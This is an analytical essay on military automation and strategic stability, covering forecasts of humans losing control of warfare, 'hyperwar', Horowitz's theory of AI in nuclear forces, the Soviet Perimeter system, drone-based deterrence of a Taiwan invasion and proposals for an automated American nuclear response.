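An imaginary air-defence crew shows how this could happen. At first the crew approves every shot. In exercises they accept nearly everything the software proposes and lose ships when they are slow, so the navy lets the system fire by itself at missiles that come within a certain distance. After a near miss, the navy extends the rule to aircraft during a massed attack. The operators now have little to approve, and a few years later the navy cuts their number from 20 to 4. Each change is reasonable, and an officer has signed every one. But if the navy then wants people to approve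 each shot again, it no longer has enough trained operators.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow found the same pressure in the US Army's plans. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) reports that the manager of the Army's main robotics programme was quick to insist that a person would approve any decision to use lethal force. Sparrow accepted this for the short to medium term but doubted that it would last. He argued that the military advantages that lead an army to buy robots are also reasons to let them choose targets and open fire, and that a human operator may become a disadvantage as battle speeds up. He still opposed autonomous weapons on moral grounds, because no one could fairly be held responsible for a robot's war crimes.

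Adams thought people might keep the largest decisions, such as whether to go to war, what to fight for and where to strike, though automated systems would increasingly supply the information behind even these. At the extreme, people might decide only whether to enter the war. In a crisis, a government that could start a war but not direct the fighting would have few ways to keep the war limited, for example by sparing the other side's nuclear forces.

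Some of the pressure Adams described exists whatever weapons the enemy has. In Altmann and Sauer's arms race, each side removes people because it fears its rival will do so. But a commander with 100 robots and too few operators has a reason to automate even against insurgents who have no robots. A treaty that slowed weapons down would therefore ease only part of the problem. Armed forces would still have to limit how many weapons they gave each operator.

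Quillette disputes that machines take over decisions, arguing that a person who programs a weapon to shoot at anyone who wears an enemy uniform and carries a rifle has already made the decision, which the weapon carries out later. This is a fair description of a simple rule in a setting the programmer foresaw. It is less convincing for Reynolds's birds, whose programmer chose three rules but not where the flock would go. Likewise, a programmer who tells a swarm to return fire has not decided to fight a particular battle with another country's swarm.

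### What became of the forecasts

Adams supported his argument with plans under way in Washington. In mid-2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee added $246.3 million to its version of the 2001 defence bill to speed up work on uncrewed combat systems. It wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft, those that attack far behind enemy lines, to be uncrewed within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. Congress wrote both goals into law.

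The armed forces missed both by a wide margin. American bombers still had crews in 2010, and so did American tanks in 2015. By then the United States had many armed Predator and Reaper drones, but these were slow and could operate safely only against weak air defences. The Army's largest effort on the ground was Future Combat Systems, the programme whose manager Sparrow had consulted. It was supposed to produce what journalists called a "robot army" by 2012, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2009.

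The autonomous munitions that Adams expected were also slow to arrive. One of them, the Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, was a small jet-powered weapon that never entered service. Sparrow describes how it would search 33 square miles for missile launchers and armoured vehicles, select a target, and choose among three settings for its warhead.

These failures count against the idea that armed forces "probably are unable to avoid" such weapons, since the richest of those forces avoided most of the weapons for two decades, partly by accident. But the Senate's goals are a poor test of Adams's main argument, because they counted vehicles without crews, and his argument is about who makes the decisions. A Reaper has no one on board, but a pilot and a sensor operator control it from the ground, so replacing a crewed aircraft with a Reaper takes no decisions away from people. And software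 can take over many decisions even in a tank or command post full of soldiers.

Other predictions have been more accurate. Small units in Ukraine operate their own robots, much as Adams foresaw in 2000. But he also expected people to rarely take a direct part in fighting, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers have fought in that war.

### Hyperwar

Military writers later revived the idea under the name "hyperwar". Amir Husain, who founded an artificial intelligence company, and John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, popularised the term from 2017. They expect the new technologies together to bring about "the minimization of human decision-making" in most of the processes of war. People would give broad instructions, and machines would plan the mission, carry it out and adapt it as conditions changed.

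The theory relies on the OODA loop, a model of combat by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, then starts again. The faster side has an advantage because it changes the situation before the other has finished responding. If one side completes a cycle in two minutes and the other takes ten, the slower side acts on information that may be five moves out of date. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, describes human loops as vulnerable and digital ones as fast and flexible. Human decisions might be "almost entirely absent" from the loop in a hyperwar, according to *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*.

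Hyperwar differs from Adams's forecast mainly in tone. Adams described a loss of control that people might regret, while Husain and Allen describe a revolution that armed forces should prepare for. By 2020 some American strategists were using Adams's two main causes as reasons to automate senior command. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) reports their argument that faster battles and the growth in sensor data made it nearly impossible for people to keep track of events. Battles that once lasted days or weeks might be over in hours or minutes, so machines would have to assess the data and possibly issue orders to units.

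The roboticist Ronald Arkin had earlier quoted Adams's sentence about fast, small and numerous weapons when arguing for autonomous systems. Arkin argued that robots could combine information from many more sources than a soldier before using lethal force, and might therefore behave better. The volume of data, which Adams saw as a reason people would lose control, was for Arkin a reason they might be right to give some up.

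New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* cites a senior executive at one of China's largest defence companies who goes further than Adams, predicting that an "AI cluster" will replace people in the national command structure. Adams had expected people to keep making decisions at that level. An executive who sells such systems has an interest in predicting them, and the remark is not evidence of Chinese policy.

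More recent American writing describes the change as partly complete. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, argues that better software is moving operators from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and might eventually remove them from it. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* reports similar warnings that AI could push battlefield decisions beyond the limits of human thought.

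### Doubts about the speed and the data

The retired officer John Gentry doubted that future armies would have so much data. Writing in *Parameters* a year after Adams's article, he criticised the Pentagon's plans for networked war, in which sensors would give American forces more data than their enemies had, leading to better decisions and certain victory. Gentry (2002) thought that this story had "fairy-tale appeal". It required thousands of computer systems to work in unison and US forces to control all the land, sea, air and space through which their signals passed.

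If Gentry was right, commanders may have too little data rather than too much. This would not necessarily return control to people, because an army that expects an enemy to jam its radio links has a strong reason to build weapons that can keep attacking without them.

Michael Ferguson (2019), a US Army intelligence officer, questions the general agreement that autonomous machines will dominate future war. He cites the Maginot Line, the French border defences that were perhaps the most advanced fortifications in the world when the Germans broke through them in 1940. The example is a good warning against relying on one technology, but it is weaker evidence that armies will avoid doing so, since France did build the line.

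Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* disputes that the drift is inevitable and argues that automating for speed is a choice. This is clearly true of each step. The navy in the example above could have kept its 20 operators and accepted a slower defence. But a slower defence may fire too late to protect a ship's crew, and Adams's forecast requires only that most commanders, most of the time, will decide that this risk is too high.

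### Johnson: human judgement becomes more important

James Johnson, a political scientist who studies AI and nuclear strategy, accepts that AI will spread through every level of war but thinks this will make people more important. Johnson's argument also starts from Boyd's loop. Machines are good at observing and can act quickly, but Boyd gave most weight to orientation, in which a person draws on experience, culture and intuition to work out what is going on. Software that learns from past data is weakest in new situations, and an enemy has every reason to create them. Johnson also draws on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of military genius, a commander's ability to judge well when information is poor and conditions keep changing.

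American doctrine agrees on this point. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes *Warfighting*, the Marine Corps's basic manual, which holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation". The manual says that a commander needs to recognise what kind of problem they face and find a practical answer, and that both abilities come from experience, education and intelligence.

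Adams and Johnson could both be right, because Johnson asks how much a war needs human judgement and Adams asks whether anyone has time to exercise it. If two swarms exchange fire within seconds, a commander's judgement would be valuable but would come too late. Johnson's position is strongest for decisions that take hours or days, such as whether an attack on a radar station was a mistake. Even with enough time, the commander would have to judge the evidence independently, and experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, give some reason to doubt that people do.

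Adams imagined that machines could run the fighting while people kept control of strategy. Johnson's most damaging point for Adams is that limiting AI to the tactical level would do little to contain its effects on strategy. For example, a drone searching for air-defence radars might destroy one that also gives warning of nuclear missiles. Under Adams's division, the machine would choose the target because the decision was tactical. The other side's leaders would then have to decide whether someone was trying to blind them before a nuclear strike, and the leaders who sent the drone may not yet know what it has hit.

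## Horowitz: the effect depends on how secure states feel

Horowitz's view centres on whether leaders trust their own missiles to survive an attack. Leaders who do can wait for better information if they lose an early-warning radar in a crisis. His two main articles on the subject are *When Speed Kills* (2019), which covers autonomous weapons in general, and a 2026 article on AI in and around nuclear forces. He worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024.

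### Speed at the price of control

In a talk on the 2019 article, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz focused on how autonomous weapons could speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield choices. A hypersonic missile also adds speed, but the officer who launches it still knows what it is meant to hit. With an autonomous weapon, a commander gains speed by giving up some control, and most commanders want both.

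This trade-off makes an arms race less certain than Altmann and Sauer expect. Ryan Grauer (2020) explains in *Article Review 137* that Horowitz starts from uncertainty. Armed forces don't know how well the weapons will perform, or how far their rivals have progressed, because so much of the research has civilian uses. Fear of what rivals are doing pushes them to deploy early, while unease about unproven weapons pushes them to wait. A race starts if the fear is stronger. In 2019 Horowitz thought the weapons were unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term, but he was less sure about the long term. The recent American request for extra funding for autonomous systems suggests that the fear has since grown stronger.

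In a crisis, speed rewards the side that strikes first, but an attacker has to predict how its own weapons will behave and how the defender's secret software will respond. Horowitz thinks that doubts about both could make states less eager to strike first. In the simple model of reciprocal fear, swarms cut the attacker's expected loss to 20 and the threshold for attacking to 0.2. A one in four chance that the swarm fails, with a loss of 60, raises the expected loss to 30 and the threshold to 0.3. Altmann and Sauer saw the same uncertainty as a cause of accidental clashes. Both effects are plausible, so uncertainty may make a deliberate attack less likely and an accidental one more likely.

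Opacity is less helpful for deterrence, because a threat works only if the rival believes it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver could win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it and so has to swerve. A state that automated its retaliation would be making a similar commitment, but Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that it would struggle to prove this to a rival because the change is in software.

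Armed forces have their own reasons for caution. They want weapons that work, not ones that attack their own side or start an unwanted war. Leaders like to keep their options open in a confrontation so that they can control any use of nuclear weapons. AI is also hard to test thoroughly, which is already a main obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Nuclear forces face what the political scientist Scott Sagan calls the "always-never dilemma": they must always be ready to launch and must never launch by accident. For this reason, General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber in 2016. These motives are strongest where a failure would be catastrophic, so a commander has less reason to hold back a cheap drone far from any border.

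### Why insecurity favours automation

Horowitz and his co-authors argued in 2019 that a state is more likely to use risky forms of autonomy when it fears for its second-strike capability, and Horowitz made this the main claim of his 2026 article. Such a state might automate its early warning to react faster, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines that can stay away from base for longer, or let machines carry out more of the launch process. A state confident in its second-strike capability gains little from these measures, so it has less reason to risk an accident.

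A rough calculation, which is not Horowitz's, shows how much difference confidence could make. Suppose a government sees a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack in the next decade, and believes that automation would guarantee retaliation. If it is 95 per cent sure that it could retaliate anyway, the chance that it will be attacked and need automation to retaliate is 0.05 per cent. If it is only 30 per cent sure, the chance is 0.7 per cent. A government that considered an accidental launch as bad as an unanswered attack would accept a risk of accident up to these levels, so the less confident government would tolerate fourteen times as much risk. The real gap could be wider, because a government that feels vulnerable probably also thinks an attack more likely.

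According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials seem to worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials seem to worry more about missing a real attack, because they doubt that their early warning systems would detect a sudden strike. China has invested heavily in AI that helps commanders make decisions, partly to avoid missing an attack.

Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed torpedo with a large nuclear warhead, is a more extreme example. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described it as a response to American missile defences. At its reported top speed, Poseidon would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the strait between Greenland and Iceland. If Russia could not recall it, Moscow and Washington might agree to stop fighting while the warhead was still on its way. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon can choose its own target.

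### Perimeter

The model case is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, but the danger was that nobody would be left to order their launch.

Horowitz and colleagues piece together how Perimeter worked from interviews with former Soviet officers, who said that commanders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system would check its link to the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to halt came within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, the authority to launch would pass to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers would fire rockets that flew over the country and transmitted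 launch codes to missiles in their silos.

On this account, a person made the final decision, but that person was a duty officer who normally had no such power and might have known little except that the sensors had detected an explosion and Moscow was silent. In Horowitz's slightly different 2026 description, Perimeter itself seems to fire the rockets after it passes authority to local commanders.

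People who should know also disagree about whether Perimeter entered service. In interviews between 1990 and 1993, Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union had investigated such a system, and possibly developed it, but had never deployed it. Vitalii Kataev and Varfolomei Korobushin said it was active, but did not make clear how much of it was automatic. War on the Rocks states as fact that Moscow deployed it, and in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that it existed and was operational. Danilevich and Surikov may have been talking about a fully automatic version. If so, most of the accounts are consistent with the Soviet Union having considered full automation but settled for a system that left the last step to a person.

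Moscow did not tell Washington about Perimeter, although a deterrent seems to work only if the adversary knows about it. Former officers said its purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could wait to see whether the attack was real, because waiting would not prevent retaliation if it was. Perimeter therefore supports Horowitz's claim that insecure states automate, but it is weaker evidence that their automation makes war more likely. It may have eased the pressure to launch on warning. But it also created a new way for a war to start, because during a crisis, an accident with a Soviet warhead that cut communications might have looked like an American attack.

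The United States automated a narrower task. From 1968 it had a system that could transmit launch orders even after an attack had destroyed its command centres, but only if a person had already activated the system. Horowitz would expect this restraint from a country with a secure second strike.

Some Americans have nevertheless wanted to go further. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes the analysts Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI to keep its nuclear forces a credible deterrent. But the Pentagon promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The proposal is awkward for Horowitz's argument because the United States is one of the countries with the least to fear. However, Lowther and McGiffin feared that American forces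 would lose their deterrent value, and Horowitz argues that how secure a state feels matters more than how secure it is.

### The life cycle of trust

States that feel insecure have a motive to automate. The risk of an accident then depends partly on how well people judge the system they are using. Horowitz expects their judgement to change in three stages.

At first, people overestimate a new technology. Horowitz calls this the automation bias period and considers it the most dangerous, because officers may believe a false warning, and leaders who overrate their own surveillance may take more risks in a crisis. He and his 2019 co-authors give the early example of VRYAN, a computer program the KGB developed during the Cold War. It compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to show the Soviet leadership when it needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data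 that matched their leaders' fears, so the program's results made the leaders more afraid. Many of those leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to trust its numerical results. The fear peaked in 1983, when Moscow reportedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise.

A hypothetical example shows how much harm overconfidence can do. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system never misses an attack, but it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. False alarms then outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. An officer who believes the system errs only once in 100 million days would conclude that an alarm is 100 times more likely to be real than false. The officer would probably not discover the mistake through experience, because he or she could serve for decades without seeing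 any alarm.

Disappointment follows, and in the second stage, which Horowitz calls the trust gap, the technology improves faster than its reputation. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles, although faster-firing designs were already mature. Horowitz and colleagues also cite experiments in which people chose human forecasters over an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better, and lost faith in the algorithm faster than in a person when each made a mistake. In another study, soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground preferred crewed aircraft to drones with the same capabilities, though other military personnel dispute that finding.

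A trust gap is dangerous because armed forces may reject a system that would help them. Software that detected missile launches sooner could give leaders more time to think, and better analysis could expose a false alarm. Horowitz still sees some value in a small trust gap, because officers who doubt a good warning system are less likely to accept its rare mistakes.

In the third stage, which Horowitz calls calibration, experience brings people's expectations into line with what the system can do. Accidents become less likely because users know when to rely on the machine and when to check it. Horowitz presents the sequence as a conceptual model that not every technology follows. DVD players improved steadily without a period of hype. An early accident can also turn an organisation against a technology altogether. Overconfidence does little harm if the armed forces never put the system into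 service.

### Can the theory be tested?

Horowitz writes that the use of modern AI in nuclear forces is at too early a stage to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability. His predictions therefore rest on theory and on analogies with older technologies.

Future evidence may be hard to interpret too. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, yet it has shown more interest than the United States in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz calls this "admittedly a large caveat" to his expectation that most countries will avoid such weapons. He suggests that Russia relies more on its nuclear forces because it sees its conventional forces as weaker. That may be right, but if a state's interest in automation is itself taken as a sign of insecurity, no case could count against the theory. A fair test needs separate evidence of how secure a government feels. China comes closer to meeting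 this requirement, since there is independent evidence that its officials fear a disarming strike. In November 2024, however, China agreed with the United States that people should control nuclear weapons. Either China has become more confident or it gave up little by agreeing.

### When AI itself weakens confidence

Horowitz treats a state's confidence as existing before AI arrives, but AI could change it. Drones and software that track mobile missile launchers or submarines might convince a government that its second strike is no longer safe. Horowitz replies that finding a launcher is much easier than destroying it. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved, all while the enemy tried to hide them. Submarines are even harder targets, because small underwater drones have little power and can send data only slowly.

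The reply is about what AI can do, but Horowitz's own theory depends on what governments believe. James Johnson argued in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that AI's effect on stability will probably depend as much on how states perceive it as on its real abilities. Horowitz and colleagues concede this, warning that a government which wrongly thought its deterrent was in danger might raise its alert level or give field commanders authority to launch. This makes the first stage of the life cycle more dangerous than it looks. A government that overrates AI will probably overrate its rival's as well as its own, so it may feel least secure when it is most willing to trust machines.

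Technical progress has also been faster than Horowitz assumed. His 2026 article cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to be about 45 years before an algorithm could conduct mathematical research. By 2026 AI was solving major open problems in mathematics. Horowitz accepts that AI-based surveillance becomes a greater threat to second-strike forces if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts expect. AI has done so, but better software does not by itself produce better batteries or underwater communications.

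### Whether trust will ever match performance

The overconfident stage may be the present one. Horowitz notes that many people think AI is in a period of hype, and he considers the danger greatest when enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy a system before researchers have fixed its flaws. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, says states have begun to integrate AI into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards. Horowitz argues, however, that armed forces are cautious, especially with nuclear weapons, and that training can teach operators where the software is weak. Faster progress might also help if it makes the systems reliable sooner.

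But calibration depends on experience. People may learn exactly how far to trust software that plans supply routes, because they use it every day. They might never reach the third stage with nuclear warning software, because nobody has experience of detecting a real nuclear attack. Developers have to train this software on simulated attacks, and Horowitz and colleagues warn that years of good performance in peacetime could persuade leaders to trust a system that then fails in a crisis.

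### Conventional war and smaller nuclear powers

A state with a secure second strike has little reason to automate its nuclear forces, but it may still build autonomous drones. Horowitz seems to have thought the drones were the greater danger. In *NTI Seminar*, Sullivan reports that Horowitz saw "some risk" in automating early warning and a potentially large risk in how conventional autonomy affects crises. A country that could quickly lose a conventional war to autonomous weapons might plan to use its nuclear weapons early. Horowitz replied in 2026 that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so even a rapid one need not undermine deterrence. He adds that this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one would then threaten the other.

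Some nuclear powers may never feel secure. Horowitz names North Korea and, more tentatively, Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate. An autocrat can also fear that his own officers might turn their weapons on the regime or refuse an order to launch. Machines would let a few loyal people control the whole force, so he might automate even if he did not expect a foreign attack.

Horowitz sees one way autonomy could make a small nuclear power more secure. Uncrewed aircraft or submarines could carry its weapons for weeks or months without returning to a base where an enemy could destroy them. Crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80 hours by 2019. But no crew would be aboard to take over if the software failed or an enemy hacked it. The stealth drone that the United States lost over Iran in 2011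 carried no nuclear weapon, but Iran recovered the aircraft and its technology.

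## The case that autonomy strengthens deterrence and restraint

Horowitz conceded that uncrewed aircraft and submarines could make a small nuclear power more secure. Others go much further and argue that autonomous weapons can prevent wars, because invasions would fail and because a machine doesn't shoot out of fear. They include American commanders, a roboticist and two nuclear strategists, who hold different versions of this view and would not accept all of one another's arguments.

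### Making an invasion fail

Deterrence by denial works by convincing an attacker that the attack will fail, whereas nuclear deterrence mostly works by threatening retaliation. The leading example is American planning for the defence of Taiwan. In August 2023 US commanders in the Pacific began to speak of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "Hellscape" if China invaded, and the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed weapons quickly. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, wants the drones to hold up an invasion for a month while his main forces arrive. In July 2026 Raymond Greene, Washington's de facto ambassador in Taipei, said that nothing would deter conflict better than turning the island into a "hornet's nest" of drones in the air, on the water and below it (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan needs a 'hornet's nest' of drones to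 deter conflict*).

An example with invented figures shows why the number of drones matters. Suppose an invading fleet has 200 transport ships and needs 150 to reach the beach, so the defender has to disable 51. If it takes three hits to disable a ship and one drone in twenty gets through, the defender needs 51 × 3 × 20, or 3,060 drones. At $100,000 each, they would cost $306 million, far less than one American destroyer. But if ship-mounted lasers cut the share that gets through to one in a hundred, the defender needs 15,300.

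Chinese reactions are the most direct evidence of whether the plan deters. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) found that official statements were scornful. A defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who promoted the idea "should prepare to burn in hell". Many Chinese military experts nevertheless take it seriously, and suggest responding with shipborne lasers, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines. Easton concludes that the Communist Party finds the plan disquieting but is probably not convinced that it has succeeded. Beijing has some reason for doubt, since much of the planned force does not exist yet. In May 2026 Taiwan's parliament approved only two-thirds of the $40 billion in extra defence spending the president wanted, and reserved it for American arms. In July the parties were still arguing over how to pay for drones.

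Critics doubt that machines can replace soldiers. Ferguson, in *Ghost in the Machine*, expects wars fought with machines to be easier to start and harder to finish, and questions whether American industry can build enough of them. Michael Carl Haas, a security researcher in Zurich, warned in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* of a danger to crisis stability. He argued that an enemy may want to destroy such weapons before their owner activates them, because they become much harder to find afterwards. The owner, knowing this, may activate them early. Taiwan could make such a strike less tempting by spreading its drones over hundreds of sites.

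The war in Ukraine tests only part of the argument. Admiral Richard Correll, who runs America's nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command, credits drones with more than 70 per cent of Russian casualties. He says they and other precision weapons make it "prohibitively costly" to take and hold land, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. That is good evidence that drones can stop an army, but most of them have human pilots, and Russia has kept attacking. Deterrence depends on what an attacker expects before a war, so better evidence would be Chinese officers saying that the drones had led them to change their invasion plans or exercises.

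### Weapons that need no radio link

An enemy can jam a remotely piloted drone's radio link, trace the transmissions to find the drone or its operator, or try to take control by sending false commands. A drone that needs no link after launch is much less exposed to these attacks. If jamming stopped nine in ten of the remotely piloted drones in the Taiwan example, the defender would need 30,600 instead of 3,060. Harper (2026) reports in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* that General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said in September 2026 that his forces must expect to be "jammed across the spectrum" from now on. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a cable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) prefer autonomy, with safeguards, because it avoids the drawbacks of a cable.

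One objection is that a weapon out of contact cannot be called back. Haas estimated that strike drones deep inside enemy territory might be unreachable for twelve hours or more. If the two governments agreed a ceasefire in that time, the drones could break it. Submarines also go out of contact, but their crews can use judgement, and they do not operate over the enemy's homeland.

Even if individual drones have no control link, a force can still be hijacked at a higher level. Torges (2026) points out in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that if a hacker sends a false order to an ordinary army, officers and soldiers may refuse it. In a largely autonomous force, one successful attack on the top of the command network could turn much of the force against its owner. Torges would limit how many weapons any one command post can send orders to, as nuclear states already do with their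 warheads.

Trials could settle much of this disagreement. An armed force could jam and deceive both kinds of drone on the same range, then count how many fail and how many hit the wrong target. It should also cancel some attacks midway and see which drones stop.

### Machines that can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin thinks robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than people do, largely because they feel no fear. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that approaches too fast because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so its designers can make it hold fire until the driver shoots, even if that means losing the robot. It also feels no anger over a dead comrade. Arkin was writing mainly about protecting civilians, but his argument also applies to a tense border, where one frightened pilot could start a war.

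The size of the effect depends on how much the owner would mind losing the weapon. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile, *L* the cost of being hit by it and *M* the cost of shooting down a harmless one. Firing is then the cheaper choice when

*p* > *M*/(*L* + *M*).

Suppose the harm from firing by mistake, *M*, is 100, and *L* is the loss from holding fire when the threat is real. For a crewed patrol plane with *L* = 50, firing makes sense only if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 0.67. For a cheap drone with *L* = 5, that threshold is 0.95, so the drone can hold fire until the threat is almost certainly real. Experiments also suggest that shooting down a drone provokes a milder response than killing a crew.

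However, a swarm that guards a coast is worth much more than one drone. If its loss is valued at 400, the threshold for firing falls to 0.2, and its programmers have reason to make it shoot early, as Altmann and Sauer feared. Arkin's argument therefore works best for cheap weapons that protect nothing important, but the greatest risk of war comes from weapons that a government could not accept losing.

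In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler objects that people who call machines morally superior are confusing consistency with morality. A machine does not seek revenge, but it cannot recognise mercy either, and if the battlefield differs even slightly from its training, it can follow its rules and still do something indefensible.

Arkin's claim is about what designers could build, so the most useful evidence would be the firing rules that armed forces actually load into their weapons. If navies program uncrewed boats to hold fire in encounters where a crewed ship would shoot, Arkin is right at least about those boats.

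### Earlier warning and more time

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, uses a case from the Cuban missile crisis to show how software that sorts intelligence could make crises safer. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. American commanders planned to bomb and invade the island during the crisis, but analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the crisis had ended.

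Senior officers make the same claim about today's systems. Correll said in 2026 that AI can flag signs of change long before an analyst would notice them. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said in 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space" but must never make the decisions itself (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*). *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how this might work. Software can compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, use an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false tracks, and detect faulty sensors. That last check could be especially valuable, because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

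Opponents reply that AI will also speed up the fighting that leaders need time to think about. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive a list of responses written by an algorithm and overlook better ones. If a warning system saves four minutes, a president gains that time only if the armed forces don't use it to fire sooner. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies for software that would combine data on missile and space threats and display it within five seconds, or ideally two. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* specifies that the results should go both to human operators and directly to automated command systems.

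Researchers could test the software on records of past launches and false alarms. This would show how well it detects missiles, but not whether it can tell an attack from a test launch. Agahi notes that telling them apart requires understanding the political situation. Whether leaders get more time depends on their own procedures. If better warning led a nuclear power to give up launch on warning, that would be strong evidence for the optimists.

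### Human decisions are opaque too

Critics often object that nobody can tell why complex software acted as it did. Filler replies that human decisions under stress have always been opaque too, because fear, memory and lack of time shape them. Software can at least record the information it used and the options it rejected, so investigators may learn more from it than from a frightened officer.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes an experiment with pilots who said they would not trust an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it anyway, then told the researchers there had been other evidence when there had not.

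But a record made for investigators is little help to a rival during a crisis, because the rival needs to predict what the weapon will do next and has much more experience of predicting people. It can also telephone a commander, which it can't do with a swarm. Mistakes may also spread differently, since a hundred drones with the same software would probably all misread the same glint of sunlight in the same way, which a hundred officers are unlikely to do. Filler accepts part of this, and thinks a simple, predictable weapon may be preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands.

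The claim that people and machines are equally opaque is too broad. Observers could test it by watching officers and autonomous weapons in the same exercises and trying to predict what each would do. If they predicted the officers' actions no better than the weapons', the opacity of machines would be a weak reason to prefer people.

### If rivals delegate

Supporters of autonomy see the pressure to match a rival that delegates decisions to machines as a reason not to hold back on autonomous weapons, since an enemy that expects to win quickly is harder to deter. Altmann and Sauer saw that pressure as a danger. Correll said that the first country to make full and responsible use of AI would gain a "possibly existential" advantage. The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield* reports that Doug Wise, a former deputy director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, shared Adams's expectation that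 weapons would become too fast for people to direct. Work, the former deputy defence secretary, had been more cautious and treated delegation as a possible response if a rival delegated first.

The argument gives a state good reason to develop defences against autonomous weapons, but much less reason to delegate everything a rival might. An automatic gun can stop a fast drone while people still decide whether to attack the base that launched it. If both sides delegate, they both risk an accident and gain little advantage over each other.

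Much of this case depends on what rivals are doing, and there is little public evidence of that. Exercises between supervised and unsupervised forces could show how large an advantage autonomy gives and for which missions. The advantage may be decisive in a dogfight but negligible in a weeks-long blockade.

### An American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) took the argument from speed furthest. They traced how the time to respond to a nuclear attack had shrunk. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles needed about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the response that fitted it and order the launch. Unlike the Soviet Perimeter system, it would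 not have to wait for a nuclear explosion.

They also considered forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, and missiles close to Russia and China that would leave those countries just as little time to respond. They wrote that the choice among these was "not our primary concern", as long as the United States dealt with its shrinking time to respond.

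*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the system in more detail. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and select a response to each. During an attack, the system would only show the president the chosen response in manual mode, but would carry it out in automatic mode. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary so. The paper's best argument is that presidents have less than ten minutes to decide and have never practised. But a president could rehearse and use manual mode without ever letting a machine launch anything.

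O'Brien disputed that the threat had changed so much. Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary missile over long distances, so it gives more warning. The Poseidon torpedo cannot reach command centres far inland, and cruise missiles fired from submarines have threatened Washington for decades. American missile submarines would survive in any case. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means a first strike has already happened. This is true, but an automatic launch would not stop warheads already in flight. The threat of one could protect Americans only by deterring the attack.

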